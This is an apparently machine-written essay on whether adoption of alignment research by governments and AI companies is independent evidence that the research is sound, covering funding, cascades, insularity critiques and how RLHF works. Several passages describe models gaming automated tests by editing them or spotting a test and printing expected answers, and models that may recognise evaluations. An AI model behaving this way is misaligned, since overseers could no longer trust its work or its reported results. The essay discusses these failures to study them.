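# Does adoption by governments and AI companies independently validate alignment research?

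## Who built alignment research and who took it up after 2022

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and scores each attempt by whether the program passes a set of automatic tests. The developers want working programs, but the training rewards passing the tests, however the model does it. The model can raise its score by writing better code, but also by editing the tests or writing code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer. Alignment researchers look for better ways to specify the goal, to notice when a model has learned such shortcuts, and to train them out. They also study what to do when a program is too long or too strange for any human reviewer to tell whether it works as intended or only passes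 the tests.

For most of its history, alignment research was a tiny field, and a few private donors paid for it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, frontier companies, meaning those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, built the field's methods into their products. Governments set up institutes to test models and staffed them partly from the field. Adoption here means taking up a field's methods, staff, concepts or tests in one's own products, agencies or laws. Whether so much adoption should count as a judgement by outsiders that the research is sound depends partly on who the adopters are and where their money and people came from.

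Almost everyone who counts funding or staff does so for "AI safety", a broader category that also includes misuse, cyberattacks and a good deal of policy work. Figures for alignment alone would be smaller, but nobody has good ones.

### A few institutes and one large donor

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. According to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, it turned to the dangers of such AI in 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford between 2003 and 2005 (accounts differ on the date). Members of the two institutes wrote most of the early influential articles, though only a minority of members had any background in technical AI research. The institutes also had early ties to industry. Yudkowsky introduced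 DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

Larger donations began in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, began making grants in the same year. Its yearly spending on technical safety rose from about $1 million in 2015 to a peak of about $82 million in 2021, with a jump in 2017 that was mostly due to a single $30 million grant to OpenAI. According to Campos and Schiff's figures, it had given the field a total of $330 million by 2023. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and claimed in the announcement to have "jumpstarted the field" (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The donor is describing its own influence,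 but the rest of the funding record supports the claim.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gathers earlier estimates of the whole field's spending. The estimate for 2017 is about $9 million, which cannot include the OpenAI grant. The estimate for 2019 is about $40 million from donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation. The second-largest funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Some smaller organizations were less independent than they appeared. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals, drew about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and most university groups on the subject probably depended on the same circle of donors. In this report, the "original patrons" are the donors who paid for most of this work before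 2022, chiefly Open Philanthropy.

For a few months in 2022, the field seemed likely to gain another funder as large as Open Philanthropy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its Future Fund in February, and by August the fund had awarded roughly $32 million to AI safety projects, judging by its grants database. By comparison, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million in all of 2023. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, the fund closed, and many recipients of grants made after 11 August had to return the money. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after the filing.

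### The uptake in events, staff and papers

The most detailed public record of what came next is a dataset, assembled in 2026, of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026. It covers foundings, papers, grants, laws and closures, and its compiler tagged each event by year, research direction and the kind of actor behind it. Excluding grants, researchers account for 29% of the events from 2024 to mid-2026, industry for 26% and government for 24%. In the earliest period, 2005 to 2013, researchers are the largest group and government does not appear. Philosophical foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in that first period to 6% in the last, while technical work on real models rose to about 60%.

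The first period contains only nine events, so the researchers' 56% share amounts to five of them. The compiler acknowledges that the counts measure only what went into the table, and that recent years were searched far more closely than early ones. Late rounds of collection looked specifically for government institutes, which would tend to raise the government count. The direction of the change is still fairly safe, since neither Britain nor the United States had a state AI safety institute before 2023, but the 24% figure is less certain.

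In a headcount published in 2025, one researcher estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. His estimate for 2022 was about 400, of whom 300 were technical. For the newer figures, he used Google's Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people worked there. For the policy bodies, he also guessed what fraction of the staff worked on AI safety.

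Readers soon pointed out both undercounting and overcounting. A machine learning academic noted that many people do safety research without belonging to a group with "safety" in its name. A member of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice.

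Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta together employ 90 of the roughly 620 technical staff on the list, about 15%. Government bodies employ 51, nearly all of them at the UK institute. The adopters' share of events is much larger than their share of recorded researchers. Part of that gap may be an undercount, since companies do not publish rosters of their safety teams. But some of it is probably real, because a summit, a law or a published company policy counts as an event and does not add any researchers to the list.

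Academic interest grew faster than either. A search that counts each paper once found 351 AI safety papers posted in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025. Some research directions are no longer specific to AI safety. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better, became ordinary engineering.

### Did government money overtake philanthropy?

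The events dataset's compiler concludes from its funding columns that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but this conclusion is weak. If it were right, the field's original funders would now be minor ones, and it would be much easier to attribute the field's present standing to other people's decisions.

The dataset has 79 itemized grants, worth about $764 million. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, accounts for about $159 million, and ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, for $74 million. Adding Canada, Australia, the European Union and three American agencies brings the government total to about $339 million. Philanthropic donors account for about $415 million. Even on these figures, governments' cumulative funding has never passed that of donors, and governments have led only in the most recent years.

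In those recent years, about $255 million of the government sum consists of announced programme budgets, some of them spread over four or five years, whereas the philanthropic entries are mostly awards to named recipients. The British entry starts from £100 million that the government announced in April 2023. If all of it is counted in that year, it is worth about $125 million, more than the roughly $76 million that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent together, but if it is spread over two years, it is less than they spent. Most of such a budget also does not reach outside researchers. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a research organisation within government and reports a little over £15 million in grant funding.

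The larger problem is that the donor figures are incomplete. The dataset records about $28 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety in 2024, and an independent tally in an update to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put that year's total for the entire field at $111 million. Yet according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation alone committed $168 million in 2024 across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). Its categories are broader than the dataset's, which explains some of the difference. But published grant lists showed only a fraction of the main donor's giving, and the figure of $46 million for 2023 comes from such a list.

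After 2024 the comparison is no longer close. Coefficient Giving reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than the dataset records for all governments across all years combined. One award, $160 million to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, matches the dataset's total for the UK institute. Other donors are also growing. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which tracks who gives what, lists the adviser Longview Philanthropy at $60 million in 2025 and an expected $350 million in 2026, though the 2026 figure is a doubled half-year total.

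British spending has also grown, but more slowly. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report puts the institute's share of a £2 billion AI plan at £240 million, and Highways Magazine dates that plan from 2026–27 to 2029–30, which works out at £60 million a year. In October 2026 the government added £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Even if the institute spent all of the new money in a single year on top of its ordinary £60 million, the total of £180 million (about $225 million) would be less than a quarter of what one foundation expects to commit in 2026.

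The claim is only partly right. In 2023 governments announced more new money than the public record shows the two main donors spending. Governments became a second source of support and have remained one, but they did not replace the donors.

These totals leave out what frontier companies spend on their own safety teams, which may matter more. The only company money in the dataset's grant total is about $9 million from an industry fund. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that four companies together spent around $32 million a year in-house, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied guessed team sizes by salaries and doubled the result to cover overheads. That estimate dates from when Anthropic had 164 employees and is surely far too low for today. Venture investors have put in another $268 million or so, but about four-fifths of it went to firms that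 sell protection against attacks on AI systems. Only one of the five recipients, Goodfire, works mainly on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

### Maturity, and two readings of the uptake

For this question, a field is intellectually mature when its members agree on its problems and on what would count as solving them, and when its results build on each other and yield predictions. Philosophers of science have offered more precise tests. Thomas Kuhn considered a science mature once its practitioners share a paradigm, a body of exemplary achievements from which they learn which puzzles to work on and what a solution looks like. Imre Lakatos called a research programme progressive when its successive theories predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating when researchers only revise its theories to fit facts already known.

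None of these includes popularity or funding. At best, adoption is a symptom of maturity, which we would expect to see if knowledgeable people had examined the results and found them good. There are also reasons to doubt that the results alone could have settled the matter. Campos and Schiff note that the catastrophes alignment researchers most want to prevent are rare or, in the case of extinction, unrepeatable, so there are few cases to learn from. They contrast this with environmental work, where researchers can measure water quality or carbon dioxide. People who share the field's concerns still disagree about whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made matters better or worse.

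Even so, there is a reasonable case for treating the uptake as independent evidence that the research has value. Frontier companies employ engineers who can see whether a technique works, and their products suffer when it doesn't. Governments in several countries, with different parties in office, decided that the problem deserved public money and technical staff. The timing makes sense, because after 2022 anyone could talk to a model and watch it fail. The field's philanthropic funders had not counted on this uptake. Coefficient Giving justified its role by arguing that competition leads companies to underinvest in safety and that governments also leave gaps for philanthropy to fill. Since companies and governments took up the research despite having reasons to ignore it, they may well have found it useful.

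The rival reading is that the uptake came from the same people, with the same motives, working in new organizations. The field's patrons paid to train many of the researchers whom companies and institutes later hired, and those researchers brought its vocabulary with them. Campos and Schiff trace terms such as "alignment" and "corrigibility" (a system's willingness to accept correction) from MIRI and the Oxford institute into industry research and government policy. Companies had a commercial reason to want models that follow instructions, whatever they thought of the field's larger fears. Politicians had to respond to a new public worry, and when the political mood changed in 2025, the British and American institutes both dropped "Safety" from their names. If this reading is right, the uptake would have looked much the same even if the field's deeper claims were false.

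The totals for events, staff and money are consistent with either explanation, and sorting adopters into "government" and "philanthropy" doesn't show which is right. The US National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research, announced $20 million for AI safety over 2023 and 2024. The events dataset lists the full sum under government, although Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it.

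## When adoption by others is evidence that a science is sound

An adoption can support only the claims that the adopter was able to check, and alignment researchers make several kinds of claim. A *problem claim* is that a certain failure will occur, for example that models will learn to game their grading. A *present-method claim* is that a technique makes today's models behave better. A *future-method claim* is that a technique will still work on systems whose output people cannot check. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, a failure may be real even though the proposed remedy does nothing for it, and a remedy may work only while people can grade the model's answers.

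When a company trains a model with a technique such as RLHF and then sells it, the company finds out whether customers prefer the result, which tests the present-method claim. The sale has almost no bearing on the problem claim, because the company would want a more agreeable product even if no model ever gamed its grading. It also has no bearing on the future-method claim, because the customers are paying for output that they can read and judge.

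To test a claim that a problem exists, an adopter must look for the problem where it might not appear. Engineers do this when they search their own training runs for models that edit the tests they are supposed to pass. Ministers who set up an institute because they fear losing control of AI act on such a claim without testing it. The institute's staff may test it later, provided they would also report finding nothing.

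Future-method claims are much harder to test, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) explains part of the reason. Most AI researchers want to show that a system can do something, but alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, including under conditions nobody has tried and perhaps when the system can recognise a test. Aviation regulators have a similar task, since they aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. But they have accident records and a good idea of how aircraft fail, and alignment researchers have neither for systems that don't exist yet.

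Researchers can approximate the future case, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one on questions whose answers the researchers already know. But to say that the result carries over to questions whose answers nobody knows is itself to make a claim about how a method will work in the future. Adoption today can still give such claims some indirect support, because if a group's claims about present models keep coming true, its forecasts deserve more trust than a stranger's. How much more depends on whether the reasons a method works now will still hold later, and a company that uses the method usually has no special knowledge of that.

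### What one more adopter is worth

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) addressed a similar problem in *Experts*, namely how much a second expert's agreement should add to a layperson's trust in the first. He argued that it should add trust only to the extent that the second expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A guru's disciples agree with him whatever he teaches, so a thousand disciples carry no more weight than the guru alone.

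The likelihood ratio expresses this test as a number. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose a company will adopt a method with probability 0.8 if the claim behind it is sound and 0.5 if it isn't. These numbers are invented to illustrate the reasoning. The 0.5 is fairly high because the company has other reasons to adopt, such as pleasing customers or attracting staff. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, so adoption is only weak evidence that the claim is sound. If ten companies decide independently and all adopt, their ratios multiply to 1.6 to the tenth power, or about 110, which would convince almost anyone who started out undecided.

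Now suppose that the ten companies hired their safety teams from the same training programme. Survey statisticians have a formula for a comparable situation, because a pollster learns less from ten interviews in one household than from ten interviews in ten towns. If *n* answers have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With a correlation of 0.6, ten adopters count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent adopters. (It is a coincidence that this equals the likelihood ratio.) Their combined likelihood ratio is only about 2. More adopters would add little, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which here is about 1.7.

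The formula is a rough guide because statisticians derived it for averages of survey answers, not likelihood ratios, and nobody has measured the correlation among adopters of alignment research. Adoption is weaker evidence when companies would agree whether or not the claim was sound, so the relevant correlation is the one that would remain in either case. The agreement an observer first sees can also arise because companies examined the same good evidence, which is no reason for suspicion.

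Refusals are also evidence, but a list of adopters omits them. With the invented numbers, a company refuses with probability 0.2 if the claim is sound and 0.5 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 0.4. One refusal therefore lowers the odds that the claim is sound by more than one adoption raises them. Eight adoptions and two refusals, all independent, give a combined ratio of about 7, compared with about 110 for ten adoptions.

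The ratio is usually higher when adoption makes the adopter give up money, speed or capability. Suppose that the method delays every release by three months. Fewer companies will adopt it whether or not the claim is sound, but most of those that wanted it only for appearances will drop out. If the probability of adoption falls to 0.4 when the claim is sound and 0.1 when it isn't, the ratio rises to 4, and one such adopter is better evidence than the ten correlated ones.

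| Observation (all numbers invented) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One adopter | 1.6 | 62% |
| Ten independent adopters | 110 | 99% |
| Ten adopters with correlation 0.6 | 2.1 | 68% |
| A hundred adopters with correlation 0.6 | 2.2 | 69% |
| Eight independent adopters, two refusals | 6.9 | 87% |
| One costly adopter | 4 | 80% |

Making adoption more burdensome does not by itself raise the ratio. If the delay had halved both probabilities, to 0.4 and 0.25, the ratio would still be 1.6. The ratio rises only if the burden deters a larger share of potential adopters when the claim is false than when it is true, which requires that they have some way to tell the difference. Sincere adopters who can't tell may give up a great deal for a mistaken claim. Some adopters also give up less than it seems, such as a company that accepts a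 delay to head off a stricter law.

### Copying, cascades and fashion

How high the 0.5 should be depends on how easily practices spread among organisations for reasons other than merit. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) identifies three mechanisms that make organisations in the same field alike. Under coercive pressure, an organisation conforms because of political influence or a need to look legitimate, as when a company publishes a safety policy because ministers expect one. Mimetic change is a response to uncertainty. An agency that doesn't know how to test a model may copy one that appears to know. Normative change comes from professional training, since people who learned the same methods bring them to whichever organisation hires them. All three could lead organisations to adopt alignment research even if the research were wrong.

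According to *Mimetic Processes*, a 1989 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, managers who lack information are especially likely to imitate organisations they see as more successful, and efficiency matters very little to their choice. These managers may also follow the state's rules at the expense of profit, because compliance makes their organisation legitimate.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, showed that people can all behave alike even when none of them wants to conform or is under pressure to. In their model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each person has one private piece of evidence that points the right way with, say, 75% probability, and sees what earlier people did but not their evidence.

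The first person follows her own evidence. Suppose it is favourable and she adopts. The second person can infer that her evidence was favourable. If his is too, he adopts, and if it is unfavourable, the two pieces cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also adopts. The third person has now seen two adoptions, which together outweigh her own evidence, so she adopts even if that evidence is unfavourable. The fourth person knows that the third would have adopted in any case, so he learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was. From then on everybody adopts, and their decisions don't reveal their private evidence. The economists call this an informational cascade.

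Their formulas show how much evidence ten adoptions in a row provide. The first has a likelihood ratio of 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25). The second multiplies the ratio by only 1.4, because the second adopter may have tossed a coin. The remaining eight add nothing, so the total stays at 4.2. If the ten had decided separately and all had favourable evidence, the ratio would have been 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000. In the long run the group settles on the right choice 81% of the time, which is not much better than one person acting alone on 75% reliable evidence.

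A group can learn even less from its members' decisions if the best-informed person decides first. Everyone else then does best to follow, so the group ends up using only what that person knew. A cautious small agency may be acting sensibly when it defers to the company or government with the most expertise, but its decision adds no independent evidence that the research is sound.

Bikhchandani and colleagues describe the routine removal of children's tonsils as a possible real case. Surgeons operated on millions of children without controlled studies to support the practice, and some children died. In 1938 the rate in some English regions was half the national average and in others three times the average, and investigators could find no explanation except local medical opinion. The surgeons were trained and saw their patients directly, but ordinary practice did not expose the error because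 a child who recovers well after an unnecessary operation looks much like one who needed it.

Cascades are also fragile. Because a cascade depends on the first one or two decisions, public evidence weaker than any one person's private evidence can be enough to break it. Abandonment can therefore be as poor a guide to soundness as adoption. If governments dropped alignment research in quick succession, that would not show that they had found flaws in it.

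The remedy in the model is to publish evidence as well as decisions. With an average of one public release of evidence per thousand decisions, the chance of settling on the right choice rises from 81% to 86%, and with ten releases it rises to 98%. The cascade also depends on people having only two options. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a result by the economist Lee that behaviour generally converges on the right choice when people can choose from a continuous range. Outsiders should therefore learn more from how much money and computing power a company puts into a method than from whether it uses the method at all.

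Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review of this literature, note that learning from others can also pool information efficiently. Research on management supports a similar view. Abrahamson (1991), in *Managerial Fads and Fashions*, challenged the assumption that organisations adopt innovations because the innovations are efficient. Management ideas often have promoters, such as consultants and publishers, and lose favour when their results fall too obviously short of what was promised. Yet Abrahamson concluded that the processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside those that spread inefficient ones. A practice that companies copied from each other may therefore still have value, but the later adoptions add little evidence to the earlier ones.

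### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

*When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), by the philosopher Boaz Miller, argues that an outsider may infer that people who agree are right if the best explanation of their agreement is that they know something. The outsider first has to rule out that they were lucky, that they share an error they can't notice, and that they agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. Miller's example of the last is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe doses but hid this, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and partly because they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

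Miller proposes three conditions, each of which a group can meet to varying degrees. The members must share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms. They must have different types of evidence that all seem to support the same conclusion. They must also be socially diverse, including in their sources of funding.

Alignment research already has trouble meeting the requirement of shared meaning. Miller describes a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo whose delegates agreed on a document largely because terms such as "family planning" could be read in several ways. "AI safety" is at least as ambiguous. A minister may use it to mean protection against cyberattacks, and a researcher may use it to mean keeping control of a system smarter than its makers. If both sign a statement in favour of AI safety, they have not agreed on what the problem is.

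Miller illustrates the diversity condition with a thought experiment. Suppose that epidemiologists and chemists, using different methods, all conclude that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Then it emerges that tobacco companies funded every study. The evidence is the same as before, but the companies' money now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A similar concern clearly applies to a field that a few donors built, though the parallel is imperfect. A donor who fears AI has no sales that depend on a particular answer, as tobacco companies do, but will naturally prefer to fund people who already take the danger seriously. A field assembled in this way may agree for that reason alone. The concern is strongest for problem claims, since the donor selected people who believed in the problem.

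Adopters who have little in common can still agree on something false, because different biases can push people in the same direction. Miller makes this point in reply to the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who argued roughly that if a large group agrees without coercion, and no shared interest or bias explains the agreement, knowledge is the most likely explanation. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, for example, doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential 1954 paper seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria were responsible, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies sold patented antacids that patients had to keep taking, and had no interest in a cure that required a single course of antibiotics. In 1984, to try to overturn the consensus, Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then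 cured himself. He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

The adopters of alignment research could form a similar coalition. Companies have commercial motives and politicians need to respond to public worry, but both would have reason to adopt the research even if its deeper claims were false. In the worked calculation, every adopter therefore has a high probability of adoption by unsound routes, however independent the adopters are of each other. Their different motives lower the correlation between adoptions but do not improve the ratio for any single adoption.

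### The insularity argument

Critics of alignment research have argued that its adopters are less separate from it than they look. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy made the most systematic version of this argument in a 2024 study in the journal *First Monday*. They describe an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, which grew out of effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in present decisions) and the study of risks to human survival.

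Ahmed and colleagues examined four areas where the community is active (web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions) and claim that these reinforce each other. For example, a student who worries about the ethics of AI joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and takes career advice from people in the same community. She then goes to work at an AI company, where she keeps up with safety research on the community's forums. As people like her spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, the community's ideas gain influence in each.

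The study is good evidence that such channels exist. It is weaker evidence about how much they explain, because Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe one community and leave out parallel ones. Most scientific fields have training schemes, shared reading and friends in government. The editors of the special issue in which the study appeared also had a point of view. They argued, as Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish.

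*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) compares AI safety with one neighbouring field, AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and looked at who wrote with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within a category. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety specialists, and ethics researchers had 68.2% with other ethics specialists. Safety researchers do keep to themselves, but only slightly more than ethics researchers, who most often criticise them for it. The figures do not show how either group relates to the rest of machine learning, and they exclude work that researchers published only on forums or as preprints, where the most closed circles would probably be.

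Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety circles are insular. Funders, non-profit researchers and company staff cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many share offices, friends and partners. To join the Alignment Forum, a leading venue for technical discussion, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. One replied, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

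The article's example of a possible fashion is mechanistic interpretability, a particularly detailed kind of interpretability research. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers were rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. The donor evidently tolerates criticism, but even a critique of the field's narrow funding relies on money from the same source.

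Insularity would matter less if outsiders regularly checked the results. Navaie coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample is tiny and Navaie was the only coder. The 95% interval for the share of papers citing such checks runs from zero to 27.8%, so they could be more common than the pilot suggests, but they are unlikely to be routine. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations openly, so the researchers seem candid enough about their doubts, but they lack outside attempts to prove them wrong.

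Companies could fill the gap, since they have the models and the staff, but they don't publish everything they learn. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. Outsiders can then see that a company uses a method but not the evidence behind its decision, which is the condition under which cascades form.

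None of this makes the claims false, since where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. If a small field's ideas became important, its people would end up everywhere because nobody else knew the subject. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle that dependent opinions add nothing is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail when people choose whom to follow by track record, because the size of a following is then some evidence of the leader's reliability.

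An even better reply is that adopters can check the evidence themselves. Goldman allowed that someone who hears a claim and then reflects on it critically is partly independent of the person who made it. An engineer may owe her training to Open Philanthropy and her vocabulary to MIRI, but when she reads a log and finds that the model has rewritten the tests, she isn't relying on either organization for that finding. Colleagues who have never heard of effective altruism can read the same log. This reply works well for present-method claims and for problem claims about failures already visible in current models, but badly for future-method claims, which have no logs to check. Adopters then have little to go on except the arguments of the people who proposed the method, and this is where the adopters' shared background matters most.

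### Four questions for each adoption

The calculation so far counts only the initial adoption, but what adopters do afterwards is often more informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe how growers in a New Mexico village took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old variety. None of the 84 growers planted it in 1945, and 60% did by 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The growers may have copied their neighbours at first, but they could judge the corn by eating it and were free to go back to the old seed. If they had kept planting it, that would have been much better evidence in its favour than its initial spread. By contrast, a government that has written a theory into law and given officials careers in administering it may keep using it long after the results have turned bad. Several governments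 did so with eugenics, which they had taken up partly by borrowing from each other.

These considerations come down to four questions to ask of any company, government or evaluator that has taken up alignment research:

1. **Which claim did the adoption test?** It may have tested whether a failure occurs, whether a technique improves today's models, or neither. Very few adoptions can test whether a technique will work on systems that people cannot check.
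2. **Was the adopter independent?** An independent adopter is one whose decision does not trace back to the original patrons' money, staff or advice. Independence comes in degrees, and an adopter who examined the evidence directly has more of it than one who took an adviser's word.
3. **Was the adoption costly?** What matters is the money, speed or capability that the adopter gave up after subtracting whatever it gained in reputation, recruits or lighter regulation.
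4. **Could the adopter have reversed it on bad results?** This requires that bad results would have become visible, and that someone with the power to stop had no strong reason to carry on regardless.

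## Training from human feedback, the method every company adopted

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has spread further than anything else alignment researchers have worked on, so if adoption validates any of the field's work, it should validate RLHF. By July 2023, it was a key part of training OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023). In the events dataset, the number of RLHF papers rose 71-fold, from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, while AI safety papers as a whole rose roughly elevenfold. Part of the rise in RLHF papers is probably due to a change of name, since early papers tended to use the term "human preferences".

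### How the training works

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. The resulting model can continue almost any passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3, the company's 2020 model, what a list in a short program was for, it wrote four multiple-choice options instead of answering, though it did answer on about half its attempts. The example comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask.

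In the usual remedy, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the developers train the model to produce similar ones. RLHF then adds three steps.

The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and a person picks the best one. People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, and they tend to be more consistent when comparing answers than when scoring each one.

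In the second step, the developers train a reward model, a separate program that reads a request and an answer and produces a score, *r*. They assume that the scores predict people's choices according to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a person prefers A to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B)))

Chess ratings follow a similar rule. A player's predicted chance of beating another depends only on the gap between their ratings, so adding ten points to both ratings doesn't change that chance.

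If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1 and answer B a score of 0, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 2.72/3.72, or 73%, since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1. The training error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. This error is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, in which case training lowers A's score and raises B's. After tens of thousands of comparisons, the scores predict choices fairly well, though people's inconsistency limits their accuracy. OpenAI's reward models predicted about 72% of the choices of the raters they had learned from, and those raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

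In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is only an approximation, and a language model that pursues its scores without restraint often ends up producing nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

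objective = average reward − *β* × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed, and *β* sets how heavily drift is penalized. If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and the reward model scores A one point higher, the best trade-off between score and drift multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/*β*). The trained model then gives answer A 88% of the time when *β* is 0.5, and 62% of the time when *β* is 2. With no penalty, it would give A every time, even if the one-point gap were a mistake.

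### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the method could work with modern neural networks. Two of the six authors worked at OpenAI and three at DeepMind, and the sixth listed no affiliation. The paper presented the work as a step towards resolving concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* among others. It also gave a practical reason for the work. Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly where someone could write down exactly what counted as success, which ruled out jobs such as cleaning a table.

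In the experiments, people watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the clip closer to what they wanted. A simulated robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 such choices, made in less than an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks with a known score, training on 700 choices worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. The results on seven Atari games were more mixed, and in one the program never got past the first level. A typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

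In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) credits Christiano with inventing RLHF, which is a little generous. The 2017 paper lists about a decade of earlier research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and claims only to have scaled the idea up to much harder tasks. Alignment researchers can take credit for making the method practical, but not for the underlying idea.

The same experiments produced an early example of the failure alignment researchers worry about. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

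OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers, which the team used to train models of three sizes. The contractors preferred the output of the smallest, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to that of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred the one trained on human feedback 85% of the time. For the largest model, the imitation and reinforcement learning stages together took less than 2% as much computing as training the original GPT-3.

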